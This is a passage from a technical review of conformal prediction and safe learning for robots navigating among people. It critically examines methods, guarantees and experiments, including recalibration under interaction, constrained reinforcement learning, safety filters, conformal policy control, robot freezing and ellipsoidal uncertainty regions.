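The method assumes a constant $\beta$ such that if the robot's commands change by at most $\Delta u$, nobody's position changes by more than $\beta\,\Delta u$ at any time in the run. After episode $j$, the engineer calibrates on that episode's trajectories and gets a radius $q_j$, which is correct for the robot's old behaviour. The forecast stays the same, so the new behaviour can increase any forecast error by at most $\beta\,\Delta u$. A radius of $q_j + \beta\,\Delta u$ is therefore large enough for the next episode.

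There is a complication, because the change in commands depends on the radius that the engineer is trying to choose. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can search for the smallest radius that works, which requires solving the planning problem many times. For a faster solution, they assume that changing the radius by one metre changes the commands by at most $L_U$. With $\kappa=\beta L_U$, the next radius has to satisfy

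$$
r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .
$$

If $\kappa<1$, the smallest solution is

$$
r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}
\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2ex]
\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j .
\end{cases}
$$

In the example with $R(q)=0.9-0.5q$, the robot started with a radius of 1.2 m, and the data suggested a radius of 0.30 m. With $\kappa=0.5$, the formula gives $(0.30+0.60)/1.5=0.60$ m, which is the radius the robot will need. The result depends on $\kappa$ being large enough. If the engineer had assumed $\kappa=0.2$, the new radius would have been 0.45 m, but the robot would have needed 0.675 m.

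The guarantee also requires a starting radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any behaviour the robot is allowed to show. As long as the planner finds a feasible plan, each new episode is then safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and this bound holds with a chosen confidence. The experiments used 95% per episode, so over 20 episodes the union bound gives no guarantee that all of them are safe.

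The method needs many runs if $\alpha$ is small. To get a guarantee for the calibration set in hand, the researchers lower the failure probability from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of runs per episode and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=1000$, the lowered probability is 6.1%. With $\alpha=0.01$, it is positive only if $n$ is at least nearly 15,000. The exact calculation with the Beta distribution would need only 299 runs, so the large number comes from a loose formula that an engineer could replace.

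Safety in each episode does not require the radius to converge. Under a stricter condition, $\kappa<1/3$, the radius provably approaches its fixed point, up to an error that depends on the amount of data.

### A car, a pedestrian and six quadcopters

In the first experiment, a simulated car has five seconds to drive towards a goal while staying at least 0.8 m from a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also moves away from the car, at a speed that falls from about 0.6 m/s at a distance of 0.8 m to 0.1 m/s at 3 m. The predictor deliberately leaves out this reaction. Each episode used 1,000 trajectories, with a coverage target of 90%.

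With the enlarged radius, the car started cautiously and the radius shrank to about 0.78 m, while coverage and safety stayed at or above the target. Without the enlargement, recalibration let coverage fall to almost zero in the early episodes, and coverage recovered once the radius had stabilised. Two methods that never updated their calibration kept a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also collapsed. Their cars took more efficient routes because the discs were too small.

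Many of these misses may have been harmless, because the reaction in this model always pushes the pedestrian directly away from the car. The experiment is strong evidence that a robot can invalidate its own intervals, but it simulates only the reaction that makes a miss least dangerous.

In the second experiment, a quadcopter with a learned policy flew among five others, and a control barrier function filtered its actions. This is close to the setting of a conformal safety filter, except that the quadcopter used one forecast for the entire flight instead of making new ones as it flew. With $\kappa=0.6$, the radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal than with the other methods.

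All four methods were safe in 100% of the test flights, including recalibration without the enlargement. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters' training among similar, collision-avoiding vehicles, which kept the shift small. The test therefore shows a gain in efficiency but cannot distinguish the methods by safety. $\kappa$ was above 1/3, so the convergence theorem does not explain why the radius settled. The stated calibration also does not guarantee that all five neighbours stay inside their regions together. The researchers computed a 90% radius for each neighbour and used the largest, but if each may leave its region in 10% of flights, the union bound guarantees joint coverage of only 50%. Calibrating on a single score per flight would have avoided this weaker guarantee.

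### How responsive people are allowed to be

The guarantee by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues holds from the first episode, while the one by Binny and Dixit holds only at the fixed point. The guarantee by Huang and colleagues covers a single plan, once the loop that produces it has converged. An early guarantee is preferable for a robot among people, but it requires a numerical limit on how strongly anyone can react, and nobody can determine this limit from a recording of ordinary pedestrians.

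The theoretical formula for $\beta$ does not solve the problem, because its value grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the pedestrian in the first experiment, at distances of at least 0.8 m, it gives about 190. By that estimate, a change of 0.1 m/s in the car's velocity could move the pedestrian by 19 m, although the car can push them at no more than 1 m/s for five seconds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious and suggest estimating the sensitivities from data, by running the robot with a range of radii and taking the steepest change they observe. Outside a simulator, this means trying small radii on people before anyone knows whether those radii are safe.

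A limit of this kind also assumes that reactions are gradual. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car at 20 km/h but step out in front of one at 19 km/h. This tiny change in speed then moves the pedestrian's path by several metres, which no useful value of $\beta$ can cover. Binny and Dixit's condition is easier to meet in such cases because it concerns the distribution of all trajectories, which hardly changes if only a few people are close to changing their minds. But those few can still cause a jump in the calibrated radius, as in the example with the 90% quantile. Huang and colleagues set no explicit limit, but they need a simulator in which people react as they do in reality.

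*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies an enlarged margin to teams of cooperating robots. The robots exchange their errors with their neighbours and calculate a margin for each type of robot, allowing for the effect of the new margins on the team. Engineers can work out the sensitivities more easily for such a team because they know how their own robots respond to each other.

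Another option is to collect data under one policy and predict what would happen under another. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) constructs joint regions for the trajectories of all agents when one or more of them change policy, and reports the intended coverage in multi-agent simulations and a simulated racing environment. According to Cherenson and Panagou, the method reweights the recorded data so that encounters typical of the new policy count more. This avoids running an untested policy among people, but the recordings must contain enough of the situations that the new policy will create. For example, reweighting cannot show how people react to a robot stopping in a doorway if the recorded robot never stopped in one.

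A predictor can also take the robot's own plan as an input, so that the forecast already includes the expected reaction. *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) reports a test with a real robot and five people. The robot was either too cautious or unsafe, depending on its risk setting, when the predictor did not use the plan. When the predictor did use it, the cautious setting gave the best average performance and the most consistent distance from people. If such forecasts anticipate most of the reaction, their errors change less when the robot's path changes, so recalibration has less to correct, although the forecasts do not restore exchangeability.

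## Training the policy on uncertainty instead of filtering its actions

A robot can use a conformal interval in three ways. It can treat the interval as a run-time constraint, which rules out actions that lead into the interval without changing the policy. The policy can also take the interval's radius as an input, and training determines how the policy uses it. Finally, training can penalize the robot for entering the interval, but nothing enforces the interval once training is over.

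The filter by Strawn and colleagues uses uncertainty as a constraint, while the controller in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) is an early example of using it as an input. The controller receives the current conformal quantile along with the robot's state. Its long-run guarantee depends on an assumption called "eventually safe", which says that if the quantile stays high for long enough, the miss rate during that time must fall below the target. This means that after many bad forecasts, the robot must be able to retreat to a situation that is easier to forecast.

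In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the interval as both an input and a cost.

### Radii as inputs, intrusions as costs

Yao and colleagues' predictor forecasts each person's next five positions. DtACI, which runs several adaptive updates in parallel, maintains a separate radius for each person and each number of steps ahead, with a target coverage of 90%. The policy network receives the forecast positions and the radii and outputs a velocity. In tests on simulated pedestrians, the radii covered between 90.2% and 92.3% of the true positions, depending on the number of steps ahead.

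During training, the cost of each step is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion, in metres, into any of the three circles drawn for each person. The first circle is centred on the person's present position, and its radius is the sum of the robot's and the person's radii plus 0.25 m. The other two are centred on the person's forecast positions one and two steps ahead, and the conformal radius replaces the 0.25 m.

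Suppose the robot has a radius of 0.2 m, the person has a radius of 0.4 m, and the conformal radius is 0.3 m. The circle around the person's forecast position then has a radius of 0.9 m, and a robot 0.7 m from its centre incurs a cost of 0.5. If recent forecasts have been poor and the conformal radius is 0.5 m, the cost at the same position is 1.0.

The filter compares the robot's and the person's positions at the same future moment, but this cost compares the robot's present position with the person's next two. It therefore discourages the robot from being where a person is about to be, even if the robot would have moved away in time. Yao and colleagues based the cost on intrusions rather than collisions because collisions are too rare to give the training algorithm much feedback. A successor, *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), replaces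 the circles with ellipses.

### A price that training adjusts

The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and a small amount for each bit of progress. The intrusion cost stays separate from the reward, and the designer sets a limit on its average total per episode. The training algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The Lagrangian version adds a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price for the cost. For every action it tries, the algorithm estimates how much more reward than usual it brought, $A^R$, and how much more cost, $A^C$. It then makes actions more likely if they have a high value of

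$$
\frac{A^R-\lambda A^C}{1+\lambda}.
$$

A unit of cost counts $\lambda$ times as much as a unit of reward, so with $\lambda=0$ only the reward counts. Training raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, much as quantile tracking adjusts a radius after hits and misses. The designer picks a limit with a physical meaning instead of guessing the size of a fixed penalty, such as the −0.25 for a collision in GA3C-CADRL. A limit of 0.4 allows intrusions that add up to 0.16 m over an average episode.

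The multiplier $\lambda$ can overshoot because the policy takes time to respond to it. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), which trains controllers for road vehicles, reports that PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier grew quickly after violations, inflated the policy updates and made the costs oscillate. The outcome also depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value, though these comparisons used only one random seed. In the formula above, dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from inflating the updates. In the crowd experiments, the average cost settled close to its limit.

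### Twenty people in a 12 m square

Yao and colleagues tested the policy in a simulated 12 m × 12 m square with 20 people who follow ORCA, change their goals at random and ignore the robot. They trained each version three times and tested it in 1,250 episodes.

| Version | Reached the goal | Collisions | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 92.67% | 7.33% | 12.9 s |
| Uncertainty as input | 94.08% | 5.92% | 13.4 s |
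| Uncertainty as input and training cost | 96.93% | 2.93% | 17.5 s |

Adding the input alone reduced collisions by 1.4 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, because each version had only three training runs and collision rates across random seeds had standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2 points. Adding the training cost then halved the remaining collisions, which is much harder to explain by chance.

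The abstract's "8.80% higher" success rate is a relative gain over SafeCrowdNav, an earlier learned policy that succeeded in 89.09% of episodes. The absolute gain is 7.8 percentage points, and the version without uncertainty had already gained 3.6 of them.

It is less clear that the conformal radii caused the rest of the improvement. No version in the experiment has the cost without the uncertainty input, and none bases the cost on circles of fixed size. The circle around the present position doesn't use a conformal radius. Constrained training with a plain 0.25 m margin might have done nearly as well.

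A second experiment varied the cost limit, with one training run for each value.

| Cost limit | Collisions | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.80% | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 3.04% | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 5.44% | 13.6 s |
| 1.0 | 5.68% | 13.5 s |
| 1.2 | 6.24% | 13.0 s |

At a limit of 0.8, the robot was about as fast as the version that received uncertainty only as an input, and collided about as often. Most of the safety gain therefore came with slower, longer routes. The designer can control this trade-off through the cost limit, but the results give little evidence that the training cost made the robot safer at the same speed.

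### Unfamiliar crowds

Yao and colleagues then tested the policy, without retraining it, in three different crowds. In the first, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s. In the second, people followed the social force model, moving as if goals attracted them and other people repelled them. In the third, people walked in tight groups. The table gives the collision rates.

| Crowd | No uncertainty | Input only | Input and cost |
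|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Some fast walkers | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Social force model | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |

The full method had the fewest collisions of the three versions in every crowd, but among fast walkers it still collided four times as often as in training. DtACI enlarges the radii when people speed up, but the policy has to respond to combinations of inputs that were rare in training. The social force model was easier for all three versions than their training conditions. Its pedestrians turn less sharply and keep farther apart.

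People in these simulations ignore the robot, so Yao and colleagues also trained policies among people who avoid it. Those policies collided in 0.9% of episodes with people who avoided the robot but in 49.5% with people who ignored it, because they had learned to rely on others to make way. The policies trained among people who ignore the robot collided in only 0.1% of episodes with people who avoided it, so training on the less cooperative behaviour protected against this particular shift.

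The researchers also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace, without further training. They show the robot yielding to a person who crosses its path and reaching a goal through a dense crowd. The measured computing time of each main module was always less than 0.1 seconds. However, they do not report the number of runs, collisions or human interventions, or compare the policy with another, so the trial shows that the system runs on real hardware but gives no collision rate. They name missed detections and the laser scanner's sensitivity to lighting as limitations.

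### Average cost and a single run

A limit on average cost only loosely bounds the chance of a collision. In a collision, the robot is at least 0.25 m inside the circle around the person's present position, so that step has a cost of at least 0.625. If the average cost per episode is 0.4, at most $0.4/0.625=64\%$ of episodes can contain a collision. The measured rate of 2.8% is far lower, but the constraint does not guarantee it. Guaranteeing a collision rate of at most 1% this way would require a cost limit of about 0.006. Even that guarantee would apply only to crowds like those in training, because the multiplier has no effect once training ends.

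*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to constrained reinforcement learning in general, that a limit on expected cost can permit rare catastrophic failures in individual runs. The conformal guarantee is also an average, but $\delta$ limits how often a run fails, while a cost budget can be met even when a few runs are terrible, if enough others are good.

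Engineers can also inspect a filter's constraint. *CoCoNav* computes the smallest margin between the robot's planned path and the conformal bounds at every step, and records each step where no available action passes the check. The share of such steps is a separate term in its bound on how often the robot comes too close to someone. After an incident, an engineer can look up whether no action passed the check or a forecast was wrong. A trained policy outputs only a velocity. An engineer could compute the same margins for its path, but making the robot act on them would mean adding a filter.

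Changing the accepted risk is easier with a filter, because its solver can use a new radius at the next step. Changing the cost limit of a trained policy requires another training run, which took 20 million steps in the crowd experiments.

The argument for training is that a filter acts late. If people already surround the robot when the filter intervenes, it may have no safe action left to choose. The filter by Strawn and colleagues looks 0.7 seconds ahead, whereas training rewards or penalises the outcome of the whole episode. Yao and colleagues illustrate one episode in which an earlier policy, CrowdNav++, heads straight for the goal until pedestrians surround it and a collision is almost inevitable. Their own policy leaves the crowd at the start and goes around it. One episode is weak evidence, but the longer routes in the results are consistent with this behaviour.

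Speed is a weaker argument for training the policy, because a filter that is itself a neural network also needs no optimisation at run time.

### Training a policy together with its filter

An engineer can also leave the filter on during training, so that the policy is trained on the results of every correction. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not reduce performance in the long run. If the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every action that could make a failure unavoidable and no others, the best policy trained and used with it earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A conformal filter doesn't meet this condition, because its discs rule out some harmless actions and miss some dangerous ones. The theorem also requires a set of states in which the robot can stay safe forever, which may not exist when people can walk into a stationary robot.

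Experiments with imperfect filters support the principle. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to correct unsafe actions, and trained a task policy to earn reward with those corrections applied. On a simulated driving task, this policy was safe in every test episode and earned a return of 19.2. A policy trained without the filter and then combined with it was safe in 98.4% of episodes but earned only 9.0, because it had never adapted to the corrections. The task had no pedestrians to forecast, and the learned filter has no formal guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way may come to rely on its filter, which would make it dangerous to remove the filter later.

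*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison in a crowd. It attaches a safety layer, a control-barrier-function filter covering the three nearest obstacles, to the policy network and trains the two together. The policy supplies the nominal action, a risk level and an extra margin for each obstacle. With 20 obstacles in a 12 m square, a basic policy reached its goal in 58.2% of runs. Adding a filter afterwards raised this to 65.0%, while joint training achieved 97.0%.

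This comparison exaggerates the benefit of joint training. The jointly trained policy also had a better network for processing its observations, and a policy with that network and no safety layer succeeded in 80.4% of runs. Wang and colleagues added the separate filter only to weaker policies. With the better network and a safety layer with a fixed risk level and margin, the success rate was 84.8%. Learning the margins raised it to 92.0%, and learning the risk levels as well raised it to 97.0%. Varying the margin with the situation therefore appears to help, but the experiment does not show how well a good policy would do with a filter added afterwards.

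In this test, the simulator gave the safety layer the true distribution of the obstacles' movements, which no robot has, instead of a conformal estimate of uncertainty. The formal guarantee is also uninformative at the chosen settings, because a total risk of up to 0.5 per step makes the lower bound on the probability of a safe run practically zero.

*Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) gives evidence for filtering a policy without retraining it. The filter lets a simulated drone act only if it can still reach a safe state. In a crowd, the unfiltered policy completed 95.5% of its runs but had 39 collisions. A filter that assumed worst-case acceleration for people had no collisions, but completion fell to 83.1%. When the filter instead adjusted its acceleration limits with quantile tracking, completion rose to 95.6%, still without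 a collision.

The crowd was the most favourable of the five scenes. The same calibrated filter reduced completion from 88.0% to 57.5% in an open area and from 82.5% to 52.0% in a pursuit scene. These scenes relied on the assumption that moving obstacles would not hit a stopped drone. Without that assumption, in four other scenes, the drone completed 38.5% of runs when the calibrated filter used braking as its fallback and 75.7% when it used a learned fallback. The unfiltered policy completed 76.2% but had 137 collisions. Training can therefore improve the fallback without changing the policy. Hu describes the absence of collisions as a statistical outcome, not an unconditional guarantee.

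None of these experiments trains a policy through a conformal filter. Doing so around people who react to the robot would require recalibrating the radii as the policy changes.

### Conformal Policy Control

A different approach calibrates the policy instead of the forecasts. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, starts with a safe policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new policy that may earn more reward but has no safety record. The method determines how far an agent may depart from the safe policy.

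Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the safe policy chooses action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi_1(a\mid x)$ the same for the new policy. The agent uses a policy in between, with probabilities proportional to

$$
\min\bigl(\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr).
$$

A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large $\beta$ gives the new policy. Suppose that at a doorway the safe policy waits 90% of the time and goes first 10% of the time, while the new policy waits 40% and goes first 60%. With $\beta=2$, the cap reduces the 60% to 20% and leaves the 40% unchanged. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one makes the robot go first a third of the time. If going first brings it too close to someone in 6% of cases and waiting never does, the risk is 0.6% under the safe policy, 3.6% under the new policy and 2% under the capped policy.

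The calibration uses records of what happened under the safe policy and weights each one by how much more or less often the compromise would choose that action than the safe policy does. In the example, a record of going first counts 3.3 times and a record of waiting 0.74 times. The calibration also adds the worst possible loss for the next, unseen case, just as split conformal prediction adds an infinite score to its list. The method starts with a small $\beta$, increases it step by step, and stops before the weighted average loss exceeds the user's tolerance $\alpha$.

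The expected loss is then at most

$$
\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,
$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures the relative change in $\beta$ when a single calibration record is replaced. With $B=1$, $\alpha=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is almost 3% instead of 2%, so a strict tolerance needs a very stable calibration. The theorem also uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

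The experiments tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which data points to learn from in three datasets, under an artificial constraint. The method held violations at the 20% target, and in some cases the program learned more accurately than it did without the limit. In the second, a small language model designed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the final designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A third test, on false claims in medical answers, used a related method that adjusts the threshold for keeping a claim instead of adjusting a policy. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. These results support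 the calibration, but the tolerances are far above the 1% in the collision experiment, and none of the tasks involves a moving robot.

This approach is attractive for a robot among people because nobody has to assume in advance a limit on how strongly they may react. The records already contain their reactions to each action, as long as the safe policy sometimes took that action and people keep responding in the same way. But the guarantee assumes a stable distribution of situations, and a robot's action changes the situation it faces next. An engineer could treat a whole run as one action, but then the probability ratios for its steps multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 80 successive actions, the ratio for the run is about 2,000. A few records would dominate the weighted average, and the calibration would keep the robot close to its safe policy.

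## Uncertainty regions that leave no room to move

A safety filter needs at least one action that passes its check. In a crowd, conformal discs can cover every path, which makes the filter's problem infeasible even where a person would walk on. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the resulting behaviour the freezing robot problem. In complex enough surroundings, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

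Infeasibility and freezing often occur together, but infeasibility is a property of the optimisation problem and freezing is a behaviour of the robot. A robot can freeze even when its problem is feasible, because standing still may be the only plan that satisfies the constraints. If the problem is infeasible, the robot's behaviour depends on the fallback manoeuvre.

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that roboticists are wrong to think freezing happens only in very dense crowds. It gives the example of a milder form, in which a self-driving car creeps across an intersection. In one study it cites, performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. In another, the robot came to a complete stop only at 0.55 or above.

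### A gap that closes with the horizon

Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3.6 m wide. Each person's centre is 0.6 m from the nearest wall, so their centres are 2.4 m apart. The robot and both people have a radius of 0.3 m, so the smallest safe distance between centres is $\epsilon=0.6$ m. The robot doesn't fit between a person and the wall, but it has ample room to pass between the two people.

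The forecast correctly predicts that both people will stay on their lines, and the conformal radius $C_h$ grows by 0.2 m for each second ahead. This leaves $2.4-2(C_h+0.6)$ metres for the robot's centre.

| Seconds ahead | Conformal radius | Required distance from each forecast | Room for the robot's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 0 m |
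| 4 | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | none |

If the robot and the pair start 8 m apart and move toward each other at 1 m/s each, they would meet in four seconds. A planner with a four-second horizon finds no path between the two people and slows the robot down. With a two-second horizon, the robot would keep going, and when the meeting was two seconds away, the predicted discs would be small enough to leave a gap. Larger discs close the gap sooner, and if a union bound over many steps makes every radius 50% larger, no gap is left even at two seconds.

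Stopping may not satisfy the constraints either. If the robot is standing in the middle of the corridor, 4 m in front of the pair, they will pass it in four seconds at a distance of 1.2 m, but the check requires 1.4 m. Driving forward passes the check because the robot meets the pair after about two seconds, when the required distance is only 1.0 m. But if more people follow close behind, this plan may also fail, leaving the robot with no feasible plan.

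### People who make room

Better forecasts would shrink the discs, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts would not stop robots from freezing. Suppose the corridor is 2.3 m wide and the two people walk 1.1 m apart. Even with a conformal radius of zero, the robot needs 1.2 m to pass between them, and there is no room at the sides. Real people would move apart a little, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot take into account the space that would open.

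His general argument is that each additional person's path takes up part of a fixed floor area. Even the robot's best path therefore gets worse as the crowd grows, and uncertainty about people's paths takes up still more of the floor. This is a serious problem for conformal filters, because their collision guarantee assumes that the robot does not change how people move. Smaller regions let such a filter work in denser crowds, but at some density it will still freeze.

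Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. He multiplies separate probability distributions over each one's path by a factor that is small whenever two paths come close. In the most probable combination of paths, everyone gives way slightly, and the robot follows its path from that combination. If someone does not give way, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around. Trautman rejected a model in which everyone yields to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive.

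He tested several planners in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. A purely reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

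These runs are strong evidence that a robot in a dense crowd should anticipate cooperation. They don't provide a coverage guarantee, because the factor that keeps paths apart is an assumption about how people behave. An engineer could put conformal regions around the cooperative forecasts, but would have to calibrate them on people reacting to this planner.

### When stopping causes the collision

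Braking is the usual fallback when no plan passes the safety filter, but a stopped robot can still be hit. *Inevitable collision states* defines the states in its title as those from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. A robot stopped in front of a cyclist who is looking elsewhere may already be in such a state if it cannot move away in time.

*Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, by Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, covers robots that have a limited field of view and do not know how their surroundings will change. In general, nobody can guarantee that such a robot will never be in a collision, so the paper uses the weaker guarantee of passive safety. Its test rules out states from which the robot cannot brake to a standstill before a collision. The test does not consider whether the braking itself endangers someone.

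Zoox vehicles sometimes braked hard unexpectedly before the Las Vegas crash. A recall notice from NHTSA (2025) covers 258 Zoox driving systems whose software could do this, for example when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. A chronology published by NHTSA describes such a case in San Francisco on 28 April 2024, when a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up behind a Zoox test vehicle. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle. According to NHTSA's closing summary, the agency had opened an investigation into rear-end collisions after sudden braking and closed it with the recall.

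These documents contain no evidence that Zoox used conformal intervals. But an oversized interval can cause the same kind of false alarm, so a larger radius is not necessarily safer.

### Ellipses instead of circles

A disc treats errors in all directions alike. If people in a corridor walk in straight lines but change speed, most of the forecast error lies along the corridor. A disc large enough to cover that error also blocks space beside them that they are unlikely to enter. In the example above, the disc's radius four seconds ahead was 0.8 m, which closed the gap. An ellipse with semi-axes of 0.8 m along the corridor and 0.3 m across it would have less than two-fifths of the disc's area and leave 0.6 m for the robot's centre.

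*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, by Ruihan Li, Ziyao Guo and Yingying Li, sets the shape of each ellipse from past errors. Let $e$ be the difference between a person's actual and forecast positions, written as a two-dimensional vector. For each person and each number of steps ahead, the method averages the products $ee^\top$ over the $n$ errors observed so far:

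$$
M=\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(I+\sum ee^{\top}\Bigr),\qquad
S=\frac{M}{\sqrt{\det M}} .
$$

The matrix $M$ has large values in directions where the errors have been large. Dividing by $\sqrt{\det M}$ removes the overall size, so $S$ contains only the ellipse's direction and proportions. (A small extra term keeps the calculation stable.) The nonconformity score is

$$
\sqrt{e^{\top}S^{-1}e},
$$

which counts an error along the long axis for less than an equally large error across it. DtACI, the adaptive update with several step sizes, then chooses a threshold $\tau$ for this score. The resulting ellipse has an area of $\pi\tau^2$, the same as a circle of radius $\tau$, so any saving in area comes from a smaller threshold. The method scores each error with the shape that was in use when it made the forecast, and only then adds the error to $M$. No error can therefore influence the ellipse that is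 meant to contain it.

The identity matrix $I$ makes every ellipse start as a circle, as if the robot had already seen an error of 1 m in each direction. That is large compared with a typical short-term forecast error. Suppose a person's errors are typically 0.5 m along their path and 0.1 m across it, a ratio of 5 to 1. After 24 errors, or six seconds in this simulator, the ellipse is only 2.4 times as long as it is wide. After 99 errors the ratio is 3.6. In a short encounter, the robot therefore gets only part of the benefit of an elongated ellipse.

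The researchers tested the method with 20 simulated people in a 12 m square and introduced three kinds of distribution shift. In the first, 11 or 12 people cross the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s. In the second, two streams merge in front of the robot. In the third, three-quarters of the people speed up during the run. In the first two crowds, the ellipses had an average area of 0.352 m², 60% less than the 0.885 m² average for circles. The ellipses also covered 2.62 to 6.07 percentage points more of the true positions.

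Neither shape reached the 90% coverage target. In the crossing crowd, average coverage two steps ahead was 73.0% with circles and 79.1% with ellipses. Ten seconds into those runs, one-step coverage was only 52% with circles and 74% with ellipses. The researchers attribute the shortfall to rapidly changing forecast errors and to the method's 1 m cap on the radius. The cap leaves the robot some room to move, but the long-run coverage guarantee depends on regions growing after misses, and the cap stops that growth once the radius reaches 1 m.

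In the main comparison, the new method's collision rate is 5.44 to 6.64 percentage points lower than that of the policy by Yao and colleagues, which uses circular uncertainty regions. The new method also changes the training, so the researchers tested circles with the new training. The table shows the collision rates.

| Crowd | Yao and colleagues | Circles, new training | Ellipses, new training |
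|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Merging | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Changing speed | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The ellipses account for most of the improvement in the crossing crowd but less than a third in the merging crowd. When people changed speed, the ellipses reduced collisions by only 0.8 points, well within the variation between random seeds. In the crowd used for training, the full method collided in 2.2% of episodes and the earlier policy in 2.7%.

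The new training puts more weight on rare, very bad episodes. Yao and colleagues adjust PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier according to the average cost of all episodes. The new method instead raises the multiplier when the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 5% of recent episodes, exceeds a budget of 8. If 95 episodes cost 1 each and five cost 20 each, the CVaR is 20 and the multiplier rises, even though the overall average is 1.95 and a limit on that average might tolerate the five bad episodes. The CVaR affects only the multiplier, and the policy update still uses ordinary step-by-step costs.

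Smaller regions also let the robot pass closer to people. In the training crowd, it spent 4.3% of the time intruding on someone's space, up from 3.1% for the earlier policy. The ellipses enter the training as a cost, as the circles did for Yao and colleagues, so they cannot make anything infeasible. The experiment supports the claim that ellipses describe forecast errors better, but it does not measure how often they would leave a feasible path for a filter with hard constraints.

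### Plans that stay feasible

A new forecast can leave a robot without a feasible plan, even if it started with one. Suppose a robot in a corridor must end its mission at the 2.8 m mark, at least 0.6 m from a person. The first forecast puts the person between 3.5 m and 6.5 m when the mission ends, so the destination is acceptable. Two steps later, a new forecast puts the person between 2.9 m and 5.5 m. The planner now has no feasible plan because the destination is 0.1 m from the new range, although the person may still end up within the first range.

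Stamouli and colleagues solve this problem by keeping the old regions. Their single conformal score covers every forecast made during a mission, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the regions are correct together. The person must then be where the regions overlap, in this case between 3.5 m and 5.5 m, and the destination is still acceptable. In general, a planned position only has to keep its distance from one of the regions calculated for that moment. If $\hat y_{\tau|s}$ is the forecast for step $\tau$ made at step $s$, and $C_{\tau|s}$ is its radius, the constraint at step $t$ is

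$$
\max_{0\le s\le t}\Bigl(\lVert p_\tau-\hat y_{\tau|s}\rVert-C_{\tau|s}\Bigr)\ \ge\ \epsilon .
$$

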